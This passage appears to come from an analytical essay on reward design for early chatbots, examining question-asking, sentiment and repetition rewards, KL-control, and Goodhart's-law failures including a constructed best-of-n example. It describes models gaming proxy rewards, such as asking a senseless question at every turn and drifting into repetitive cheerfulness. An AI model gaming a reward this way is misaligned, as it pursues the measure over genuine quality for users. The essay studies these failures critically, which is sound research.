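Most people would probably rank these replies in the opposite order, or at least rank the nonsense last. In the terms of the survey on reward hacking, the proxy is misspecified before any training starts. The rule also gives half a point to "I cried when I heard", which isn't a question.

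Saleh and colleagues tightened the rule by rewarding only replies with both a question word and a question mark. "I cried when I heard" no longer gets half a point, but neither does the real question "Was that hard for you?", and the nonsense still gets full marks. Neither version takes the user's message into account, so neither can distinguish a follow-up question from an abrupt change of topic, although Huang and colleagues had found that only follow-ups predicted liking.

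A better detector would help with some of this. But no formula based only on the reply can identify follow-up questions, because whether a question is a follow-up depends on the message before it.

### Sharing out credit for a long conversation

The 2019 set also included the number of words in the user's response and the length of the conversation. Length is awkward to use as a reward because it belongs to the whole conversation, while the training algorithm needs a number for each utterance. Jaques and colleagues divided it up with the formula

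$$r_n = \gamma^{N-n} N, \qquad n < N,$$

where $N$ is the total number of utterances, $n$ is the position of the utterance being scored, and $\gamma$ is a discount. If this is the training discount of 0.5, a conversation of ten utterances gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the ninth, 2.5 to the eighth, 1.25 to the seventh, and so on down to about 0.02 for the first. The ninth and eighth together get about three quarters of all the credit.

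So most of the reward goes to the turns just before the user left. But people usually leave a chatbot conversation because they no longer want to talk, and the last few replies are as likely to have driven the user away as to have kept her there. Rewarding the last turns most makes sense in a game, where the final moves before a win are often the ones that won it.

The formula gives an opening line less reward the longer the conversation it starts. An opening that leads to ten utterances gets about 0.02, but one that leads to twenty gets 20 × 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.00004, because the discount for distance from the end lowers the reward far more than the extra length raises it. Credit passed back from later utterances doesn't correct this, since training discounts that credit too. A discount factor close to 1 would spread the credit much more evenly, and with $\gamma$ = 0.99 the opening of the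 longer conversation would get the higher reward.

### Choosing eight rewards out of thirty

By 2020 the group had about 30 candidates. Besides those already described, they included the length of the model's reply, the model's own laughter, the *toxicity* of its language according to a classifier trained on online comments, and *specificity*, which is higher for messages with rarer words. A designer could easily have argued for any of them.

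Jaques and colleagues chose among the candidates by looking for ones that were higher on replies users had upvoted. To compare candidates with different units, they expressed each candidate's averages as *z-scores*, the number of standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

This is better than choosing rewards by citation alone, because it checks each formula against the reactions of people who were actually talking to a chatbot. The test is still fairly weak, because users voted rarely and a few of the 30 candidates could pass by luck. The votes were also on replies from chatbots that had not yet trained on these rewards. Users who upvoted cheerful replies from those chatbots would not necessarily want every reply to be more cheerful.

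Specificity and conversation length both failed this test. For length, the formula may be part of the reason. If the comparison used the credit assigned to each utterance, then with a discount of 0.5 it mostly tested whether users upvoted replies near the end of a conversation, which has little to do with whether they upvoted replies in long ones. The result is therefore poor evidence that length is unrelated to satisfaction. For specificity, Jaques and colleagues point out that a chatbot with no store of knowledge can't say much of substance, so a rare word in its replies may often have been a mistake.

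The final reward was a weighted sum of eight parts:

| Reward | What the program computes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Emoji score of the user's response | 0.10 |
| User laughter | Count of strings such as "ha" in the user's response | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity | Closeness of the two speakers' messages in meaning | 0.15 |
| Word similarity | Overlap between the words of the two messages | 0.15 |
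| Bot question | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | Emoji score of the model's reply | 0.10 |
| Bot conversation repetition | Repeated words in the conversation, made negative | 0.15 |
| Bot utterance repetition | Repeated words in the reply, made negative | 0.15 |

This list doesn't match the paper's account of how the researchers chose it. According to the main text, they trained on the rewards that matched the votes. The appendix lists eight measures that did: user sentiment, user laughter, sentence similarity, word similarity, bot sentiment, the two kinds of repetition, and the model's own laughter. The final reward also has eight, but it includes question-asking instead of the model's laughter, and the paper doesn't explain why.

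The appendix may contain an error. Or the researchers may have kept the question reward from the 2019 set because they trusted the research on listening, or dropped the laughter reward because a chatbot that constantly types "haha" is tiresome. Whatever the reason, the question reward is the only part of the final set without reported support from the votes. The case for it rests on the finding that people who ask more questions tend to seem more attentive.

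### Where the weights came from

The votes helped to decide which rewards to use, but not how much each should count. Jaques and colleagues tried only three sets of weights. They started with equal weights, then slightly raised those for repetition and for the similarity between user and model. To choose among the three sets, they chatted with the resulting models. This is a reasonable way to build a prototype, but the balance between, say, laughter and staying on topic therefore reflects the taste of a few researchers.

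The 2020 set gives user-side rewards much less weight than the 2019 set did. In 2019, the seven weights were all between 0.12 and 0.16, and about 70 per cent of the total went to user-side rewards: sentiment, sentiment transition, laughter, words elicited and conversation length. The largest weight went to questions, which the researchers had described as easily exploitable. In 2020, user-side rewards have 20 per cent of the weight, interaction rewards 30 per cent and bot-side rewards 50 per cent. Although the project set out to learn from people's reactions, the model could raise most of its final reward through its own choice of words.

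A reward's weight is only a rough guide to its influence, because a reward that varies a lot between replies affects the total more than one that hardly changes. A user who types "hahahaha" adds four to the laughter count, while a question adds at most one to the question score. To correct for this, Saleh and colleagues subtracted each reward's mean and divided by its standard deviation before combining the rewards. They then gave avoiding repetition a weight of 0.5, questions 0.25, sentiment 0.15, and similarity and low toxicity 0.05 each.

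### The question reward in later work

Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) also rewarded asking questions in *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, citing the same study by Bodie and others, but they did not reuse the formula in training. Their training conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues in which every utterance is labelled by purpose, and they rewarded utterances labelled "Questions". This fixes the detection problem, because "Was that hard for you?" can be labelled as a question and "I cried when I heard" as a statement. The reward still treats a follow-up question the same as one that changes the subject.

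For automatic evaluation, however, Cho and colleagues went back to matching strings. They counted any reply with a question word or a question mark as a question, so "I cried when I heard" would get full credit because it contains "when".

Their other three rewards show how the reasons for a measure can change as researchers reuse it. One penalises similarity to a list of dull replies, much as Li and colleagues had done. Another rewards expressions of surprise, on the grounds that surprise builds trust and holds attention. The last rewards long replies: a reply of fewer than five tokens loses 0.2, and one of fifteen or more gains 0.5. They cite work on XiaoIce, Microsoft's social chatbot, as evidence that length is a sign of engagement. Jaques and colleagues had cited the same work for the number of turns in a conversation, which depends on whether the user chooses to stay, but the length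 of the model's own reply does not reflect that choice.

Cho and colleagues also asked ten people to chat with the models and rate them, but the empathy ratings may not be an independent check on the reward. Raters were told to give the lowest score when most replies "were short or showed little concern", and the middle score when some replies had an emotional tone or asked a question. A model trained to write longer replies and ask more questions would therefore tend to get higher empathy ratings, even if the people talking to it felt no better understood.

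## What models did when trained on those formulas

For the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues started with a log of 46,061 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. They deleted profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs so that the model would not learn bad behavior from users, which left 45,179 exchanges. They scored the logged replies with the reward formulas and trained the model to choose words that would earn higher scores.

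The log contains people's responses only to what earlier chatbots wrote. If the model writes something new, nothing in the log can show how a person would respond to it.

### Why plain Q-learning overrates replies it has never seen

Q-learning gives every possible next word a value, which it updates with the rule

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s_{t+1}, a').$$

The value of a word is the reward that follows it plus the discounted value of the best possible next word. The next word's true value is unknown, so the model uses an estimate, $Q_T$, from a slowly updated copy of itself.

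The problem comes from taking the maximum. Suppose that every next word is equally good, with a true value of 0, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will on average be about 1.4 too high with eight options, as in a typical video game, and about 4 too high with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the update then passes half of that error back to the previous word.

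In a live setting this optimism is useful, because the model tries the overrated word, gets a poor response and lowers its estimate. A model trained on a fixed log can't test its estimates this way. No user in the log had responded to "where did you say to me?", so the data could not correct the model's high estimate of that line. Researchers call such mistakes about actions missing from the data *extrapolation error*.

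The model that asked a senseless question at every turn was a plain Q-learning model of this kind. It also made its lines as long as the system's 30-token limit allowed. The question formula gives a long question no more reward than a short one, so exploiting it doesn't explain the length. Perhaps the model overestimated the value of adding another word, so that estimate was always higher than the one for stopping.

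### The KL penalty and the cautious estimate

Jaques and colleagues called their remedy *Way Off-Policy* learning. One part keeps the model close to ordinary language, and the other makes its estimates more cautious.

The cautious estimate uses *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network. The researchers ran the copy that supplies $Q_T$ five times, with different parts switched off each time, and kept the lowest estimate. For example, if the estimates are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for a familiar reply and 0.2, 1.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 for a strange one, the strange reply has the higher average (2.4 against 1.96), but the familiar reply gets the higher score because its lowest estimate is 1.8 and the strange reply's is 0.2.

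The KL penalty enters through the objective

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{KL}[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)].$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the model in training would produce it, and $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the base model would. $\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]$ is the average reward for what the trained model writes, and $c$ sets the weight of the reward. Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 2, which halves the reward. $D_{KL}$ is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over what the trained model writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the trained model often writes things the base model would rarely write.

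For a single word $a$ in state $s$, the objective comes to

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of the trained model. The $\log p$ term favours words that the base model finds likely. The $-\log \pi$ term is larger when the trained model is less sure of its choice, so it discourages the model from settling on a few stock lines.

Suppose that when the user says she has finished her thesis, the base model asks "What was it about?" 10 per cent of the time and otherwise asks nothing. If a question earns a reward of 1, a model that only maximises reward will ask one every time. Under the KL objective, the best policy for a single choice multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/c}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $c$ = 2, the factor for the question is 1.65, and its probability rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. A garbled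 question that the base model would produce once in a million replies would still appear fewer than twice in a million.

The penalty blocks nonsense well but does much less to prevent blandness. "Have a great day" is already a likely line for any model trained on casual chat, so a model can use it much more often with little penalty.

On the podcast Talk RL, Jaques traced the method to work she did around 2016 on generating music and molecules. A model rewarded only for how easily chemists could make its molecules would produce long carbon chains, which are useless as drugs, while a model trained only on known molecules would not improve on them. The KL penalty combined the two kinds of training.

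The researchers tried the penalty with ordinary Q-learning (*KL-control Q*) and with a variant (*KL-control Ψ*) that replaces the maximum with a smoother function of all the estimates. They also adapted an existing method, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which draws candidate words from the language model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This limits the choice to plausible words, but the choice among them still depends on the estimates.

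### Warmer reactions and lower ratings

The base model in the main experiment was a VHRED, a recurrent network with one part that tracks the conversation and another that generates the words. It had 76.6 million parameters and used only the last five utterances as context. Training it took about six hours, and reinforcement learning took another half hour per model on a single graphics card.

The 80 online workers each rated seven or eight chatbots, for 600 ratings in all. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so a total can range from 5 to 35. Each chatbot in the results has about 40 ratings. The table also gives users' votes during the chats and the *human reward*, which is based on how warmly users responded. Both are z-scores, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

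| Model | Total rating, with 95% interval | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Plain Q-learning with dropout | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

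The KL penalty worked as an engineering technique. Jaques and colleagues report that the KL-control models were rated significantly higher than the other trained models (p < .005), and they highlight this improvement in the abstract. That test excludes the base model, which was rated higher than all of the trained models, as they report later in the paper.

The base model outscored KL-control Q by 3.85 points in total, and their intervals don't overlap. Diversity accounts for 1.40 points of the gap, fluency for 0.95 and empathy for 0.80. On overall quality, the base model scored 2.65 and KL-control Q 2.23, a difference within the margin of error. Raters clearly found the trained model more repetitive and less fluent, but with 40 ratings for each model, it is less certain that they thought the conversation as a whole was worse.

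Users' votes during the chats agree with the ratings, favouring the base model's replies over those of any trained model. The KL-control models beat the base model only on the human reward. That measure is unreliable, because plain Q-learning, the model that asked senseless questions, also scored slightly higher than the base model on it. Raters gave plain Q-learning 1.15 for diversity, where the lowest possible score is 1.

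One of the sample chats suggests how a model can get warm replies from users without getting a good rating. The KL-control model opens by wishing the user a great day, and the user thanks it and calls it sweet. A sentiment classifier would probably score the user's reply highly, but the user may only have been polite.

There is little evidence that the dropout estimate helped. Jaques and colleagues say it modestly improved fluency, but in their main results fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 when they added it to plain Q-learning. The total rose by 0.68, well within the margin of error.

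### One reward at a time

The researchers also used the full Way Off-Policy method to train eight models, each on a single reward. One learned from the users' votes and the other seven from formulas.

| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Total, with 95% interval | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 15.48 ± 1.97 | 0.05 |
| Word similarity | 2.58 | 2.98 | 14.60 ± 2.00 | −0.18 |
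| Users' votes | 2.53 | 2.88 | 14.53 ± 1.96 | −0.07 |
| User sentiment | 2.60 | 2.90 | 14.40 ± 2.25 | 0.05 |
| User laughter | 2.53 | 3.05 | 14.28 ± 1.96 | 0.01 |
| Bot question | 2.43 | 2.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 | 0.09 |
| Sentence similarity | 2.05 | 2.38 | 12.85 ± 1.77 | −0.11 |
| Bot sentiment | 1.90 | 1.88 | 12.05 ± 1.91 | 0.14 |

Rewarding the model for reducing repetition gave the best total score, and rewarding its own cheerfulness gave the worst. Rewarding it for user sentiment gave the best quality score, which Jaques and colleagues take as a sign that implicit signals are important.

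The intervals of all eight totals overlap, so the data support little of this ranking. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equally good, so a fairer test compares each difference with its margin of error, the square root of the sum of the two models' squared margins. Of the 28 pairs, only the best and worst models differ by more than that margin (3.43 against 2.74). At the usual 5 per cent error rate, one or two such differences would appear among 28 pairs by chance. On quality, user sentiment leads word similarity by 0.02 and the votes by 0.07, and both differences are negligible.

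None of the eight models scored higher than the base model's 16.03. By the same calculation, the models trained on the bot sentiment and sentence similarity rewards scored clearly lower, and the comparisons for the other six are inconclusive.

Still, some of the results are informative. The bot sentiment model drew the warmest reactions of the eight but got the lowest ratings, so reactions and ratings diverged here too. The sentence similarity reward was meant to keep the chatbot on topic, but raters gave the model trained with it 2.03 for relatedness, against 2.43 for the base model. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reward worked. The model trained on votes received fewer votes than all but one of the others, probably because users had voted too rarely for it to learn much.

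According to the paper, the model that learned from users' laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful. In the Talk RL interview, Jaques joked that the researchers had built "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train". After noticing a general drift towards politeness, they wrote new measures of it that look for phrases such as "no worries", "happy for you" and "you're the best".

With this method, KL-control Ψ, the model trained on all the rewards together got a lower total (11.30) than any of the eight trained on a single reward. The comparison is rough because different workers may have rated the combined model and the single-reward models. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that mixing several imperfect rewards cancels out their faults.

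### A second base model, but not a third experiment

The appendix to the 2020 paper reports the same comparison for a second base model, a VHRED with extra training to track sentiment and meaning. This base model scored 18.59 and the Way Off-Policy model scored 14.67. The paper presents this as a similar result from another experiment, but the appendix largely reprints the ratings from the 2019 paper. The 2019 paper, the main 2020 results and this appendix therefore count as two findings rather than three.

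Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that none of their trained models rated higher than this base model. The shortfall is clearer in the reprinted ratings than in the main 2020 results. The quality rating alone fell from 3.11 to 2.33, more than the margin of error. All eight models trained on a single reward also rated well below the base model. The one rewarded for user sentiment rated highest of these, at 15.40, followed by the one rewarded for questions, at 14.71.

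The model trained on user sentiment had the highest quality score of the single-reward models in both experiments, and in the 2019 ratings its total was 2.40 points above that of the model trained on votes. Jaques said on Talk RL that imperfect implicit signals had done better than thumbs up and down votes. That is fair for user sentiment in 2019, but not for implicit signals in general. The laughter model did no better than the votes model in 2019, and in 2020 the votes model's total was slightly higher than the sentiment and laughter models' totals.

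### Training on whole utterances

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues got better ratings with a different kind of training, called VHRL. Before a VHRED network writes a word, it draws 600 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and these numbers guide the whole utterance. VHRL treats that draw as an action. If the utterance gets a high reward, training shifts the distribution towards similar draws and also makes the individual words more likely, as ordinary REINFORCE does.

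This should help most with rewards that depend on the whole utterance. In the training curves, the two methods were equally good at raising sentiment and lowering toxicity, which depend largely on word choice. VHRL was better at avoiding repetition, because it is hard to tell word by word whether a sentence repeats an earlier one.

The conversations came from self-play, so the model could try a new line, have the formulas score it, and adjust, which Jaques and colleagues' models could not do. Each conversation began with a random opening sentence from the training data and stopped after seven utterances, because longer ones tended to degenerate.

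One hundred online workers rated the results after at least three turns with each chatbot, on four measures (empathy was not among them), so totals run from 4 to 28. These are the models trained on all five rewards together, with the untrained ones for comparison:

| Model | Quality | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.26 | 14.49 |
| Base model (VHRED) | 2.84 | 4.43 | 14.27 |
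| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 3.67 | 13.84 |
| Transformer, no reward training | 2.62 | 3.23 | 12.36 |
| VHRL with its two levels trained separately | 2.46 | 3.61 | 12.24 |
| Earlier offline method (KL-control Ψ) | 2.17 | 3.13 | 11.17 |

Saleh and colleagues conclude that VHRL is the only technique that improved both the rewarded behaviour and the overall ratings. But it beat the base model by only 0.22 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. In the study by Jaques and colleagues, the margins of error on total ratings were mostly between one and two points. Unless the raters in Saleh's study agreed far more closely, a difference of 0.22 could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that VHRL, unlike the offline method, did not lower the ratings.

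Training against toxicity also cut swearing by more than two thirds, from 1.5 per cent of the base model's replies to 10,000 test messages. But the model trained only on low toxicity did not always answer well. When told that it was an idiot, it replied that it spent a lot of time in its sunroom.

The results for single rewards look better still, but they are harder to interpret. The VHRL model trained only to ask questions had a quality score of 3.27, well above the base model's 2.84, but the base model's score comes from the other comparison because this one has no row for it. The printed totals are also wrong, or follow a rule the paper doesn't explain. The question model's four scores add up to 15.48, but the paper prints 14.14, and every other total in that table is too low by a similar amount. The question model's printed total is slightly below the base model's 14.27, but the correct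 sum is more than a point above it. The question model ranks first among the single rewards either way.

Whole-utterance training probably gets too much credit for the improvement over the offline method. Word-level REINFORCE, which also used self-play, had a total score 2.67 points higher than the offline method's, and adding the utterance level raised it by only another 0.65. Most of the improvement came with the change from a fixed log to self-play, but other things changed at the same time. For instance, the loss that Saleh and colleagues give has no KL penalty, and the model never had to predict how a real user would react.

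### Why the trained models fell short

Jaques and colleagues partly blame the rewards. They write that the set "proved insufficient to achieve higher human quality ratings", at least with the data they had, and that it probably doesn't cover everything that makes a good conversation. The bot sentiment results support them. The model trained on that reward became more cheerful and users responded more warmly, but its ratings still fell. More data would not have helped if it had only made the model better at being cheerful.

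But bad rewards can't be the whole explanation, because diversity fell whatever the reward was. The base model scored 4.05 for diversity, and the eight single-reward models scored between 1.88 and 3.05. Even the model trained only to avoid repetition scored 2.95, and its reward is unlikely to have caused the drop. Diversity also fell in the 2019 ratings, from 4.66 for the base model to 3.31 for the best single-reward model. Something about the offline training itself seems to have made the models' writing less varied.

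The researchers suspected that the models had too little data. A model trained on so few conversations may settle on the narrow range of exchanges that happened to earn high rewards. Jaques likewise said on Talk RL that the models had probably overfitted to a very limited amount of data. Two findings fit this explanation. In chat transcripts, the models trained on the combined reward repeated themselves more than the base model, although 30 per cent of that reward was for not repeating. Diversity scores were also better under self-play, where a model can generate as many conversations as it needs.

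One comparison is weak evidence against a shortage of data being the main problem. The models in the 2019 paper learned from 14,232 exchanges and those in the main 2020 experiment from 45,179, but the gap to the base model was similar, at 3.92 and 3.85 points. If a shortage of data was the main problem, tripling the data might have narrowed the gap more. However, the base models and the mix of rewards also differed, and even 45,179 exchanges is a small number for a model that chooses from 20,000 words at every step.

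Repetition was the largest part of the shortfall but not all of it. In the main 2020 experiment, the base model would still lead KL-control Q by 2.45 points without the diversity scores. But a repetitive chatbot probably also seems less fluent and less caring, so the five ratings are not fully independent.

The models were also weak. The base model scored 2.65 out of 7 for quality, so all these comparisons are between chatbots that people didn't much like. A KL penalty can only keep a model close to what the base model already does, which here was poor. A better base model might have produced enough good replies for the rewards to reinforce. The second base model, which people liked somewhat more, lost just as much from training, but it was hardly larger, at 95.4 million parameters. By comparison, the InstructGPT model that Jaques mentions on the podcast, a sibling of ChatGPT, has 1.3 billion.

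On balance, the offline training probably explains most of the lost diversity, and the rewards explain why warmer reactions did not bring better ratings. The experiments can't cleanly separate the two effects, because nobody trained a model on the same rewards with plenty of live conversation. Saleh and colleagues came closest, but they left out users' reactions, so their better ratings aren't evidence that rewarding users' sentiment or laughter helps.

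These models date from before 2020, were tiny by later standards, and could barely stay on topic. Their results clearly show that reactions and ratings can diverge, but not how much a modern model would gain or lose from the same rewards.

The KL penalty has lasted better than the reward formulas. Jaques pointed out on Talk RL that it became part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model can score replies nobody has seen, whereas her own models had only the logged examples. According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, code from 2019 strengthened the penalty during training when the model had drifted beyond a target distance and weakened it when the model had stayed closer. One current open-source project fixes the penalty's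 strength at 0.05.

Researchers have made less progress on rewards for whole conversations. In a later invited talk, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Jaques argues that reinforcement learning for language models is still largely limited to improving a single response. One project she describes rewards a model for learning about the user over several turns, a more demanding idea of curiosity than counting question marks, and reports better personalisation for new users.

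## Why a sign of good conversation can fail as a training target

A measure that was higher on the replies users upvoted can still fail once a model trains on it. This can happen in four ways, and a fix for one often does not help with the others.

### Four causes of failure

The simplest cause of failure is that the measure correlates only loosely with quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this *regressional* failure and models the proxy as the true goal plus random noise. A very high score then usually reflects both quality and luck, so the reply is worse than its score suggests, though still better on average than one chosen at random.

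A behaviour can also accompany quality without causing it. Attentive people ask questions, but they also remember the answers and notice when someone is upset. If those other habits make the conversation good, adding questions won't improve a model's conversation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* failure, and one of their examples is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. Someone who picks out the human conversations with the most questions may well find the attentive speakers, but making a model ask more questions doesn't give it their other habits.

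The relation may also weaken or reverse when someone asks a great many questions. Huang and colleagues tested only two moderate levels of question-asking, and extending their results in a straight line would imply that asking more is always better. This is a form of *extremal* failure, in which optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone has observed its relation to the goal.

Finally, the model may learn to give replies that no person would, such as "Where did you say to me?" Psychology studies can't show how much listeners like such questions, because the participants don't ask them. Manheim and Garrabrant would count this as extremal failure too, which they compare to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. But it needs a different fix from asking sensible questions too often, because a senseless question is bad even once.

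They use another category, *adversarial* failure, for agents that work against the measure to pursue their own goals. The results of the experiments on these small chatbots don't require that explanation.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes *n* candidate replies to a message, and a program sends the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers call this *best-of-n sampling*. It involves no training, but like training, it favors replies with high proxy scores, and a larger *n* strengthens this effect.

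Ninety-nine per cent of the candidate replies are ordinary. Their proxy scores and their quality each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.3. The other 1 per cent are exploits. They have a proxy score of 6, which ordinary replies almost never reach, and a quality of −3, which is very poor.

Take *n* = 4. The chance that none of the four candidates is an exploit is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. In that case the program sends the ordinary reply with the highest score. The highest of four draws from a bell curve averages 1.03, and because the correlation is 0.3, the expected quality is 0.3 × 1.03 = 0.31. If there is an exploit, it wins and the quality is −3. The overall expectation is therefore 0.961 × 0.31 − 0.039 × 3, or about 0.18. In general,

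$$E_n = 0.99^n \times 0.3\,m_n \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.99^n),$$

where $m_n$ is the average highest value among *n* draws from the bell curve.

| Candidates | Chance of an exploit | Expected quality without exploits | Expected quality overall | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.01 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.75 | −1.63 | 4.72 |

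When the proxy is only loosely correlated with quality but has no exploits, quality keeps rising as candidates are added, though the gains are small. With exploits, quality peaks at five candidates, falls back to about zero at sixteen and is very poor at a hundred. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would choose a hundred candidates.

Checking the measure beforehand might not help much. A random sample of 50 replies has a 60 per cent chance of containing no exploits, in which case the developer would find a modest but real correlation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about learned reward models, which can be accurate on average and still fail on the kinds of replies that optimisation favours.

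Real reward models show the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford to ask people about every reply, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimised against the proxies. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

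$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000.

They also explain why loose correlation alone can't cause the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

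*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the proxy as the goal plus an error, and shows that the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the harm is slight. But if huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The 1 per cent of exploits in the constructed example are a crude version of such errors.

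### Setting the dose directly

The example doesn't show how the amount of a behaviour matters. Reward training is a poor way to study this because it changes the model in many ways at once. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) directly controlled how often a behaviour occurred, without using rewards, and asked people to rate the resulting chats.

The researchers trained their base model on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two strangers, each given a short invented personality, get to know each other. They controlled repetition, specificity (the use of rare words), relatedness to the partner's last message, and the rate of questions. For questions they used *conditional training*. They put training examples into groups with known proportions of questions, labelled each group, and later used a label to request a question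 rate for a whole conversation. The label did not specify which messages should contain questions. For relatedness and repetition they used *weighted decoding*, which raises or lowers the probability of particular words as the model writes, and for specificity they tried both methods.

They tested 28 versions of the model. More than 100 online workers rated each version after a six-turn chat, answering eight questions, mostly on a four-point scale. Other workers chatted with a person instead. These are the results for the question rate, after an adjustment for harsh and lenient raters:

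| Replies containing a question | Engagingness | Listening | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.19 |
| Human partner | 3.04 | 3.32 | 3.35 |

See and colleagues conclude that a model is most engaging when it asks a question in about two thirds of its replies. Only 28.8 per cent of the human messages in the dataset contained a question. Raters thought the model listened best when it asked one in about half of its replies, so the best rate depends on which quality a developer wants.

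The shape of the curve is uncertain. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and even the gap between the best and worst engagingness scores, 0.25, is only about 1.8 times the uncertainty of the difference. The scores are consistent with a peak in the middle, but also with a nearly flat line that dips at the end. Only 11.9 per cent of raters said that the model with a question in almost every reply asked too many. The researchers point out that the task told people to get to know each other, and that asking so many questions may be less welcome in ordinary life.

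These results suggest that the number of questions was not the main problem with the model that asked a senseless question at every turn. See and colleagues' baseline model asked a question in 80.9 per cent of its replies and scored 2.29 for engagingness. A controlled version with nearly the same rate, 79.7 per cent, scored 2.87. In the baseline, 46.9 per cent of two-word sequences had appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 1.3 per cent in the controlled version. People seem to tolerate a lot of questions if the questions vary and make sense.

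Specificity shows a much clearer peak. Engagingness was 2.41 when the model strongly favoured common words, 2.96 when its words were about as rare as those in the human conversations, and 2.39 when it favoured rare words even more. At that last setting the score for making sense also fell sharply, so raters were probably reacting to nonsense and not just to too many unusual words. Weighted decoding is prone to this problem. When the researchers used it to control question-asking, it could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?", so they switched to conditional training for questions. If a method for increasing a trait also breaks the language, it is easy to confuse too much of the trait with an exploit of the measure.

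No relatedness setting did better than the unadjusted model. The researchers measured relatedness by cosine similarity between word and sentence embeddings, much like the sentence similarity reward. A mild push towards the partner's topic lowered engagingness from 2.97 to 2.83, which is within the uncertainty, and the strongest push lowered it to 2.06. The researchers had expected the mild setting to help because the model ignored the user less often in 100 examples they had checked. But raters found that the model made less sense and listened slightly worse at that setting.

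Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity was higher on upvoted replies. Both results can be right. Replies that suit the message will often be close to it in meaning, so similarity can help identify good replies even if forcing a model to make its replies more similar doesn't improve them. The two studies used different models, though, so this is only one possible explanation.

The ratings also depended on what the researchers asked. They measured engagingness by asking people how much they had enjoyed talking to the user, and humanness by asking whether they thought the user was a bot or a person. The most engaging model was within 0.05 points of a human partner on enjoyment but a full point behind on humanness. Asking more questions may have made the model seem less human, although that trend is also within the uncertainty. Training a model to improve one of these ratings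 would not necessarily improve the other.

### What each remedy fixes

The KL penalty mainly addresses exploits, and it works best on those the base model would hardly ever write. Under the KL objective, with the reward halved as in the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, the best policy in the constructed example multiplies the probability of an exploit by $e^{6/2}$, or about 20, before rescaling. If exploits make up one in a million of the base model's replies, they remain negligible, and expected quality rises to 0.15. If they make up 1 per cent, their share grows to 15 per cent, and expected quality falls to −0.33. The penalty therefore offers little protection against exploits that the base model already produces regularly.

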